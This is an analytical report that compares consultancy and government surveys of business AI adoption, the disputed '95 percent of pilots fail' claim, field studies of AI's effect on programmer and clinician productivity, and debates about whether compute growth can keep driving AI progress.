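The Census Bureau could learn more about firms' trials of AI without adding a question, by comparing each firm's answers over time. The published percentages do not track individual firms, so a steady 25 percent could come from the same firms every time or from a constant turnover of firms trying AI and giving it up.

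## Consultancy surveys of pilots and scaled use

The Census Bureau asks whether a company uses AI, and consultancies also ask how far along its adoption is, so their surveys are the most direct evidence on whether most businesses that use AI have moved from pilots to scaled use. But the consultancies don't draw their respondents from a national register of firms, and each defines "scale" in its own way.

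### McKinsey's phases

McKinsey ran its latest survey online from 4 May to 8 June 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues report answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, weighted by each country's share of world output. If a country produces a quarter of world output but supplies a tenth of the answers, each of its answers counts two and a half times.

These weights do not adjust for company size or interest in AI. Thirty-six percent of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, which make up a tiny fraction of the world's firms. Of the roughly 1,500 respondents who answered questions about their own use of AI, 72 percent were executives or senior managers.

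In McKinsey's survey, 89 percent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, up from 88 percent in 2025. McKinsey asked those respondents which phase their organisation had reached. The previous year's report, *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), defines the phases.

| Phase | Definition | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
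| Experimenting | Any use or early testing of AI | 32% | 22% |
| Piloting | Putting AI to work on a first use case | 30% | 34% |
| Scaling or fully scaled | Spreading AI across the organisation, or having finished doing so | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are shares of organisations that use AI. As a share of all respondents, the bottom row is about 33 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026, which is why the 2025 report also says that "one-third" were scaling.

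The six-point rise is probably real. In two simple random samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3.4 points. McKinsey's samples were not random, and weighting the responses widens the margin of error, but the company recruited similar groups in both years.

It is less clear what the rise means, because the definitions mix how much a company uses AI with whether its use is growing. "Any use" counts as experimenting, so a law firm whose 30 lawyers all draft with a chatbot every day could belong in the lowest phase if it has no plans to do more. But the franchise company with a voice agent in five of its 2,300 locations could say it was scaling. In 2025 only 7 percent of organisations using AI called themselves fully scaled. The 2026 report combines this group with organisations that are still scaling, so readers can't tell from it whether the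 7 percent has grown.

Respondents don't seem to apply the definitions strictly either. In 2026, 47 percent of all respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, while 39 percent said it was scaling AI. Since chatbots are AI, the second figure should be at least as high as the first.

Fifty-four percent of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of those from smaller ones. The gap is widening for agents, with 40 percent of respondents from large organisations saying they were scaling them in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Agents had still not spread far inside most companies. No single function, such as IT or marketing, had more than 12 percent of respondents scaling them, compared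 with 10 percent in 2025.

Some of the other answers are better signs of routine use than the phases are. About a fifth of respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. Like the large metered bills in Anthropic's accounts, this suggests more than small trials. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided not to buy software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. That is a stronger commitment than a pilot, though respondents could answer yes on the basis of a single such decision.

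### Profits, jobs and forecasts

AI use has spread, but survey respondents report about the same effect on profit as before. Thirty-seven percent said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39 percent in 2025, a difference well within the margin of error. About 6 percent in both years were what McKinsey calls high performers, meaning they attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and described its value as "significant".

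The flat profit figure is consistent with the newly scaling companies really using AI more widely. A company that has just extended a tool to more departments pays for licences and training first and may see savings later. Many respondents also can't know how AI has affected profit, because profit depends on prices, wages and demand too. Eighty percent said AI had made them personally more productive, which they are better placed to judge, although they could be wrong about that as well.

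Respondents overestimated how much AI would change the size of their organisation's workforce. In the 2025 survey, 32 percent expected AI to reduce it over the next year, and 13 percent expected AI to add jobs. In 2026, 14 percent reported a reduction and 8 percent an increase, while two thirds saw little or no change. The two samples contained different people, but Tinkoff and colleagues report the same pattern among the 552 respondents who answered in both years.

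The share of respondents who expect cuts in the next year has since risen to 39 percent. If they overestimate by the same proportion as before, about 17 percent will report cuts in 2027.

The firms in the Census Bureau's survey forecast their own use of AI in late 2025 much more accurately. Adopting a tool is largely a firm's own decision, whereas cutting jobs depends on how well the tool works and how much work there is to do.

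Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 25 percent of respondents surveyed in August and September 2025 said their organisation had moved at least 40 percent of its AI experiments into production, meaning normal operation. 54 percent expected to reach that level within three to six months. For that forecast to hold, the share would have had to more than double by March 2026.

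Deloitte took this as evidence that the path to value was "clear and achievable", but its own account of why pilots stall gives reason for doubt. A project planned for three months can take 18 once engineers try to connect it to a company's other systems. McKinsey's figures also suggest slower progress. The share of AI users that were scaling rose by only six points in the ten months between its two surveys, a period that covers all of Deloitte's forecast. The two firms measure different things, so this is not a direct test, but a sudden doubling in production would probably have led to a larger rise.

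### What Deloitte and Bain count

McKinsey classifies organisations, whereas Deloitte asks what share of an organisation's experiments have reached production. A company that has put one of its two pilots into production passes Deloitte's 40 percent threshold, while a company with 39 working systems from 100 pilots does not. Starting more pilots also lowers the rate. If a company has three of its ten pilots in production and launches five more, it needs another three successes to reach 40 percent.

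The 25 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many companies have moved past the pilot stage or what share of pilots succeed. If a quarter of companies have deployed at least 40 percent of their experiments and the rest have deployed less, the average share deployed per company could be anywhere from 10 to 55 percent.

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior people in 24 countries who were involved in their organisation's AI work. Every organisation already had at least one AI system in daily use, which meets the weakest definition of production. The sample suits a study of companies already committed to AI, but it can't represent business in general.

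Respondents to Deloitte's survey said that just under 60 percent of workers had access to approved AI tools, up from under 40 percent a year before. Fewer than 60 percent of the workers with access used the tools in their daily work, and that proportion had barely changed. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that fewer than 36 percent of employees used approved AI tools every day, even at these committed companies. The estimate leaves out people who use their own accounts. Deloitte also found that 37 percent of companies were using AI with little or no change to their processes.

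Bain's *Executive Survey* comes closer to measuring the success rate of pilots. In the third quarter of 2025, 40 percent of pilots in software development, 32 percent in customer service and at least a fifth in several other areas had moved to production at scale. Bain says these results correct the "popular misconception" that AI never gets beyond the pilot stage. Even in software development, the most successful area, most pilots had not reached scale, though some were presumably still running.

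Bain's survey had 197 respondents, and 73 percent of their companies used AI in software development. The 40 percent figure is therefore based on about 144 companies, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about eight points. Bain also does not define "scale".

Its figures on results show how a high rate of satisfaction can go with a low rate of measurable return:

- 59 percent of companies were using generative AI to a meaningful extent.
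- In about 80 percent of their cases, the technology met or exceeded expectations.
- Of the satisfied respondents, 62 percent also reported better business results or a successful transformation.
- Of those, 78 percent could point to higher revenue or lower costs.

Multiplying the four percentages gives Bain's reported figure of 23 percent of all respondents. Depending on the number chosen, a headline could say that generative AI works in four cases out of five or that it produces a return at fewer than one company in four.

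| Survey | Fieldwork | What counts as being past the pilot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | The organisation is spreading AI across its business | 44% of organisations using AI |
| Deloitte | August–September 2025 | At least 40% of the organisation's experiments are in production | 25% of organisations |
| Bain | July–September 2025 | The pilot is in production "at scale", without a definition | 40% of software pilots, 32% in customer service |

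All three firms sell advice on AI. Tinkoff, for instance, is a global leader of QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business. The most convenient finding for a consultancy is that AI projects can succeed but rarely do, and that success depends on how a company goes about it. Clients would stop paying for projects that always failed and would not need help with projects that always succeeded.

McKinsey attributes the results of the high performers in its survey to redesigned workflows and committed leaders. BCG's *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value* divides the market into a small group of winners and a much larger group making little progress. Its winners have at least five AI applications and say they have captured at least 75 percent of the value they expected, which is easier for companies that expected less. The divide may still be real, because most new technologies benefit some companies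 before others. But none of these surveys tests whether the recommended practices cause success or whether successful companies simply have more money and attention to devote to them.

The same firm can use its surveys to support opposite messages. An article in TechNode Global cites Bain's quarterly survey for the claim that fewer than 20 percent of companies have scaled generative AI in a meaningful way. It says most are stuck in "pilot mode" and recommends redesigning the business with AI at the core. The surveys may come from different quarters, but without a definition of "meaningful" or "scale", nobody can tell whether companies made progress between them.

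Google's *The ROI of Generative AI* reports that 74 percent of organisations are already seeing a return on their investment. Google sells the technology, so it has a direct commercial interest in reporting high returns.

### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

The best-known figure on AI pilots is much gloomier. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported in *The GenAI Divide* in July 2025 that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They worked with NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another.

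The business magazine Fortune brought the report to a wide audience with Estrada (2025), *MIT report*, headlined "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Three days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) explained that investors had read the findings as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not exactly what the research had found.

The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and collected 153 survey answers from senior leaders at four industry conferences. The 95 percent figure comes from a chart showing the share of organisations that had investigated, piloted and successfully used AI tools. The chart separates custom or task-specific tools, such as a system for analysing contracts, from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sixty percent of organisations had investigated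 one of the custom or task-specific tools, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had succeeded with one. For chatbots, the figures were 80, 50 and 40 percent.

Subtracting each stage from the one before shows where the other 95 percent went.

| Out of 100 organisations | Custom tools | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Never investigated | 40 | 20 |
| Investigated, but ran no pilot | 40 | 30 |
| Ran a pilot without success so far | 15 | 10 |
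| Succeeded | 5 | 40 |

Of the 95 organisations without a successful custom tool, only 15 had run a pilot. Another five had run pilots that succeeded, so the success rate was five in 20, or 25 percent. For chatbots, the rate was 80 percent. A headline about failed pilots should therefore have given failure rates of 75 percent for custom tools and 20 percent for chatbots.

Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) makes the same objection, drawing on a critique by Werbach, and adds that the chatbot results look like "decent success". BigDATAwire complains that the report barely explains how it reached 95 percent. Readers can reconstruct the number from the chart, but doing so makes the headline look worse.

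The report also uses the 5 percent figure inconsistently. Its summary states that 5 percent of "integrated AI pilots" are earning millions, that 95 percent of organisations get no return, and that 5 percent of organisations have brought a custom tool into production. A note under the chart defines success as a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, as judged by users or executives. The appendix defines it as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable indicators, with returns measured six months after the pilot. A tool that saves each employee an hour a week could meet the chart's definition of success and still be counted as "zero return".

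The six-month observation period is also short, and the researchers acknowledge that it may understate success. According to the same report, companies with more than $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation.

Another finding in the report is very hard to reconcile with a 95 percent failure rate. Tools that companies developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools they built themselves about 33 percent of the time. Whatever the mix, the overall deployment rate would have to lie between those two figures. A 5 percent success rate could still be right if most deployed tools brought no clear benefit, but then those failures happened after the pilot stage. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organisation had started since January 2024 and how many it now used at scale. The answers would have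 been enough to calculate a proper success rate, but the report does not publish one, and says it lacks precise data on the total number of projects.

The sample is too small for much precision. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 interviewed organisations, it represents about three of them, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16 percent. The researchers also admit that organisations that agreed to discuss their difficulties may be unusual. Paul Roetzer told readers of the Marketing AI Institute not to put "any weight" on the study, which he called statistically invalid. His criticism is fair for the 5 percent figure but goes too far for the interviews, which give plausible reasons why companies abandon tools.

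The researchers also had a stake in the diagnosis. They conclude that pilots stall mainly because AI tools don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work, and they list NANDA's own framework among the technologies that will help. They add that companies have little time left to choose a supplier.

Later surveys do not support a 95 percent failure rate for pilots. Deloitte's results imply that the average company had put at least 10 percent of its experiments into production, and Bain found that between 20 and 40 percent of pilots had reached scale. The NANDA chart's own 25 percent falls within Bain's range. The later surveys also have weaknesses, and their respondents had reasons to sound successful, but the sources agree reasonably well when their figures all refer to pilots.

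The NANDA report was closer to the truth about large profits. McKinsey's high performers were 6 percent of respondents in both 2025 and 2026, almost the same as NANDA's 5 percent. Only a small minority of companies could credit AI with a substantial part of their profit. That is a much higher standard than getting a pilot into daily use, and much ordinary office software would not meet it.

Studies of successful companies cannot be used to estimate the failure rate either. *Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) was designed to document cases that had already delivered value, so it can describe what those companies did, but not how many others did the same and gained no value.

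### Nine in ten firms, or one in five

In the spring of 2026, 89 percent of McKinsey's respondents reported regular use of AI, while the Census Bureau's figure for American firms was about 20 percent. Much of the gap may come from McKinsey counting people and the Census Bureau counting firms.

In a hypothetical region, 95 small firms have 10 workers each and five large firms have 2,000 each. Nineteen of the small firms and all five large ones use AI. These 24 firms employ 10,190 of the region's 10,950 workers, or 93 percent. A statistical office that counted firms would report that 24 percent use AI, while a consultancy that surveyed a random sample of workers would find that about 93 percent have an employer that uses it, and both figures would be correct.

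The real figures are harder to reconcile than those in the example, which assumes that every large firm uses AI. In the Census Bureau's surveys up to early October, only about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees did. Even if all of McKinsey's respondents had worked for American firms of that size, we would expect only about 41 percent of them to report that their firms used AI, less than half the share McKinsey found.

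People who use AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. For a true rate of 41 percent to appear as 89 percent, users would have to be almost 12 times as likely to respond as non-users. The question's wording and the respondents' seniority probably matter too, as they did in Yotzov and colleagues' four-country survey of executives. McKinsey's respondents come from 97 nations, but that probably matters less, since executives in the four-country survey reported the highest use in the United States.

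According to Bain's *Survey*, 95 percent of American companies were using generative AI by the end of 2024. The Census Bureau's rate at the time was still below 10 percent, based on an older and narrower question. The difference in wording alone can't plausibly explain so large a gap, so the companies Bain counted must be a very different group from American businesses in general.

### Are most users past the pilot stage?

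McKinsey found that 56 percent of organisations that use AI were still experimenting or piloting in 2026 rather than scaling, even though it defines scaling generously. If the share that is scaling keeps rising by six points a year, it will reach half in mid-2027, but two surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

The claim is probably true in this loose sense for organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, since 54 percent of respondents from those organisations said they were scaling AI. Under a stricter definition, it would probably be false. Even among organisations with more than $5 billion in revenue, fewer than half had reached the scaling phase in 2025, counting the few that were fully scaled.

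The overall share would be lower than 44 percent if every firm counted equally, because McKinsey's sample heavily overrepresents large organisations. In 2025, 29 percent of respondents from companies with less than $100 million in revenue said they had reached the scaling phase, and most of the world's businesses are far smaller than that.

However, the distinction between piloting and scaling barely applies to the smallest firms. If all five employees of an estate agency write their listings with a chatbot, the agency has deployed AI across its whole business, perhaps within a week of first trying it. Its owner could still choose "experimenting", since that option includes any use. The surveys may therefore understate routine use at small firms and overstate how thoroughly large firms have adopted AI.

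McKinsey could use the responses of the 552 people who took both of its surveys to find out how many pilots turned into routine use, but it has used them only to check its comparison of job forecasts.

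## Field studies of what business use produces

A company can use AI in every department without producing more. To find out whether routine use changes output, researchers need to measure what people produce and use a comparison group to estimate what they would have produced without AI. Most of this research is about software development, partly because programmers' tools record every change to the code.

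Programmers save their work in small sets of changes called *commits*. When a piece of work is ready, they submit it as a *pull request*, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. A *release* is a version published for users.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

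AI may not explain the whole increase. The team compared each developer's output before and after they began using an AI coding tool. The comparison group included 113 colleagues who never used one. In its main estimate, the team removed changes that affected everyone in the same month and attributed a gain of 1.46 times to AI.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The effect averaged 42 percent over all the months after adoption in the simplest model, but only 14 and 18 percent in two models that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted. Neither of the lower figures is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these two models understate the effect because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to adoption.

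The main reason to doubt the conclusion is that developers chose when to start using AI. An enthusiastic engineer might adopt it and begin working harder in the same month. However, longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But because volume doubled, the number of unmerged pull requests per developer rose from about 1.9 to 6.6 a month. The share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though counting reversals doesn't detect code that works today but is hard to maintain later.

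By April 2026, the average developer at the company was using $856 worth of Claude Code a month, up from $42 the previous July. This came to about $19 per pull request. At that monthly rate, ten developers would use enough in a year to make a company one of Anthropic's $100,000 customers. Heavy spending on AI at this company went together with more finished work, although a count of pull requests doesn't measure the work's value.

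He and his colleagues call their results an "upper envelope" because conditions were favourable. The company was young and keen on AI, did not limit spending on the tools, and had a lot of new code. In code collections started before 2022, the gain was 12 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 44 percent in newer ones. A bank with decades-old systems would probably gain less.

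### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who were using AI without leaving a public trace.

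Researchers measured output at six stages, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete tools, which came before coding agents, only suggest code as a programmer types.

| Stage | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | About +1,600% |
| Files changed | +51% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +50% |
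| Releases | +10% | +30% |

The 180 percent is an average of individual percentage gains, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 60. The least active developers had the largest percentage gains. For agents that work alongside a programmer, commits rose by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and 62 percent in the most active. Weighting the four groups by their commits before adoption gives an increase of about 70 percent in total commits, compared with the published average of 109 percent.

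The release figures cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. This group is smaller and probably more active, so some of the drop from commits to releases could come from comparing different people. Demirer and colleagues report that the drop remains when they estimate the effects separately at different activity levels.

People may adopt new tools just as they start a busy period, which is the main threat to the study's findings. To test this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23 percent. Bias of that size could not explain the gains in commits from AI tools. The study also covers only public projects, so it misses most of the software that companies write for themselves.

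The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions from Google's stores did not rise either.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps are not reaching users. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. But the number of apps that do reach users could still have grown. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number with at least ten ratings would, at those rates, rise from 8,400 to 11,200. App store data also exclude software that companies build for their own staff instead of buying.

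### Trials that programmers no longer want to join

Randomly assigning who uses AI avoids the bias that arises when enthusiasts choose to adopt it, but much of the randomised evidence comes from artificial settings. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 suitable studies of programmers' productivity, ten of which were randomised trials. Seven of the 14 took place in laboratories and only three in companies.

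The best-known trial of experienced programmers at work is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a follow-up with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

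The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less time (15 percent less to 9 percent more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

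METR considers the follow-up unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some people too.

This reluctance is good evidence that AI had become a routine tool for these programmers, but not of how much it helps them. People often misjudge their own speed, as METR found in its first trial.

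### Doctors' notes

Outside software, some of the most careful measurements are of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of AI, describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions. They compared how working time changed for the 1,809 who adopted a scribe with how it changed for those who did not.

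Clinicians who adopted an AI scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight scheduled hours, or about 3 percent of scheduled time. Their total time in the electronic records system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they may have spent some of the time they saved on other work in the system. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, and those with the most paperwork to cut may have been the most eager to try one.

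*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports on a smaller pilot at one medical group, where most participants said that a scribe saved them hours a week outside clinic time. The records system showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The comparison is inexact because the two figures cover different kinds of work and the measured one includes only heavy users of the tool. The gap between reported and measured savings is still a reason for caution about surveys in which people say that AI has made them more productive.

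### Where the gains go

The software studies suggest that code review is the first bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company filled the gap with AI tools. The share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. This saves work only if the AI tools review well, because otherwise people will later have to fix the problems the tools miss.

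It is unclear how widespread this is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For pull requests that did, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy AI users caused most of it.

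Demirer and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much a bottleneck costs. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If the previous stage produces G times as much as before and people put in the same effort, the model gives:

gain at the next stage = (0.75 ÷ G³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code increases output at the next stage by 43 percent. Even unlimited code would increase it by only 59 percent, because the first term shrinks to zero while the second stays at 0.25. After five such steps, from lines of code to releases, the maximum gain is about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent measured for autocomplete. Agents increased releases by more than this limit, presumably because they also help with later stages.

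The two constants come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results, which assumes that every stage works the same way. The exact limit is therefore not very reliable, but the mechanism is plausible, because a firm that speeds up one step of a process soon has to wait for the next.

The small gains in older code suggest that integration is another bottleneck. How a firm organises its work can matter as much. A doctor who saves 16 minutes on notes may benefit by going home earlier, but the clinic treats no more patients unless it changes its appointment schedule. Finally, customers may not want the extra output. App store data can't show whether new apps have few users because the apps are poor or because people already have enough.

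### Late returns or no returns?

Executives report that AI has had little effect on productivity so far. This could be because AI does not improve most businesses much, or because the benefits of a general-purpose technology arrive late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Later research found that computers raised productivity after a delay, mainly in firms that also reorganised work and trained their staff.

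Such a delay occurs because reorganisation takes time away from ordinary work before it brings any benefit. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace productivity gains from AI to firm-specific knowledge that staff build up by doing the work. They infer this knowledge from job descriptions, which are an indirect measure of what a firm has learned.

At the coding company, developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after adoption and 1.99 times after nine. This rise appears to fit this account, but the models also improved over the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two causes. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month without a model release, they found one as large as those in months with releases.

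Demirer and colleagues favour better models as the explanation. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect declined and then levelled off under two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the study, showed no growing benefit. If Demirer and colleagues are right, a firm gains little by practising with an old tool, and its early pilots may be worth less than supporters of the delayed-returns argument assume.

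A company could separate the effects of practice from those of better models by keeping some teams on an older model while others upgrade. To tell whether returns are delayed or absent, researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years, record when each one changed its training, staffing and workflows, and measure final results such as sales per employee or patients treated. If returns are delayed, they should appear first in firms that reorganised early, and later adopters that copy those firms should see them after a shorter wait. If results stay flat even in reorganised firms, delay is a poor explanation.

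Such a study also needs a comparison group that stays untreated. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI agent that Alibaba ran with 647 customer service workers in August 2024. The trial lasted 17 days, and the company began giving the agent to all its workers the next day, which left no untreated group in which to look for later effects.

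## Arguments and forecasts about where the field is going

Field studies measure the effects of tools that firms already have. Forecasts of what comes next depend on whether developers can keep increasing compute and how much progress would slow if they could not.

### Scaling will continue to drive progress

The best-known case for scaling is Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use more and more computation work best in the end. Sutton reasons that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers soon have far more of it than when they started. He adds that search and learning keep improving as computation grows, whereas methods that build in human knowledge help at first and then level off.

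In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

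OpenAI describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold each year.

Sutton's first premise supports only part of this plan, because he was writing about computation that gets cheaper by itself, and most of the recent growth in training runs came from higher spending. At the current rate of improvement, cheaper chips alone would make a training run about four to seven times larger in five years. Growth of 5 times a year would make it more than 3,000 times larger, and investors and customers would have to pay for the difference.

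A critic can also accept Sutton's history and still doubt the plan. The essay compares kinds of methods and does not predict that any particular one, such as training language models on text, will keep improving. In each of his examples, the gains came after researchers switched to a different approach. Scaling laws do predict that today's methods will keep reducing loss, but they don't predict how useful the models will be, and their predictions depend on developers finding enough good data.

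### The field is returning to research

Sutskever told Patel that pre-training was a low-risk investment because a company that added compute and data could count on a better model. But the supply of data is finite, so developers have turned to reinforcement learning, where they have to choose what to train on. Sutskever suspects that they often choose tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on.

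He also thinks that models generalise far worse than people, and that a hundred times more scale would improve them but not transform them. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thinks another student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, will probably have the better career.

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, has made a similar point about driving, which teenagers learn in about ten hours. One reply is that evolution has given them excellent vision. Sutskever answers that evolution can hardly have prepared people for mathematics or programming, yet they learn those efficiently too. If he and LeCun are right, researchers need to find a different way for models to learn, though it might also require many chips.

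Sutskever's last premise is that past breakthroughs needed little compute. AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he equates to about two of today's. He concludes that a company needs a fair amount of compute to prove an idea, but not the largest amount in the world. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, and he considers its research compute sufficient because the company does not have to serve customers or develop product features.

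Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard only after researchers had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A company with 50 ideas and too few chips might not recognise the next Transformer among them. Patel added that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than Safe Superintelligence's total funding. Sutskever answered that the larger companies split their compute among many products and lines of work.

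Developers spend a high share of their compute on work other than final training runs, but this is only weak evidence for a return to research, because much of that work may be preparation for the next large run. The amounts show that research at the leading companies is industrial in scale, but those companies may be spending far more than a discovery requires. If a small developer found the next major method with a few thousand chips, that would be much better evidence for Sutskever's view.

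### Compute growth must slow

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that the leading developers cannot keep increasing their compute at the present rate. His argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.
2. Their compute is growing about 4 times a year, and the world's about 3 times.
3. Their share cannot exceed 100 percent, so eventually they can grow no faster than the world's supply.
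4. The world's supply cannot grow 4 times a year for long, because the cost would become too large for the economy.

If the two companies start with 20 percent, their share after t years is 20 × (4 ÷ 3)^t percent. That gives 36 percent after two years, 63 after four and 84 after five. It would reach 100 percent after 5.6 years, though other users would presumably resist long before then.

This date is much less certain than the limit. If the world's compute grows only 2.5 times a year, the two companies reach the limit in 3.4 years. If their growth slows to 3.5 times a year while the world's compute keeps tripling, they take more than ten years to reach it.

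Once they run out of room, sustaining growth of four times a year would require the whole industry to add four times as much computing capacity each year as it did the year before. A dollar buys 30 to 49 percent more computing each year, so spending would have to grow 2.7 to 3.1 times a year. The table starts from Epoch AI's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and compares that spending growth with growth of 70 percent a year, roughly the recent rate for the largest cloud companies.

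| Year | Spending needed for fourfold growth | Spending at 70 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7–3.1 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $7–9 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| 2030 | $19–29 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

$1 trillion is almost 1 percent of the world's present output. If spending grew fourfold a year, it would reach roughly a fifth or more of that output by 2030. Even at 70 percent a year, it would reach nearly 5 percent.

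The best reply is that revenue from AI may fund its expansion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual companies already use revenue from better models to buy more chips. But that revenue comes from customers, who could afford to spend several trillion dollars a year only if AI made the economy much larger. Epoch AI allows for this exception.

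Epoch AI does not predict a sudden end to progress. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute had been tripling every year, spending then stopped growing, and chips kept improving by 30 percent a year. If no old chips were retired, the stock would still grow by a factor of 1.9 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the progress of AI agents. It measures progress by METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In the paper's model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute went from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, a time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would then double every 14 months.

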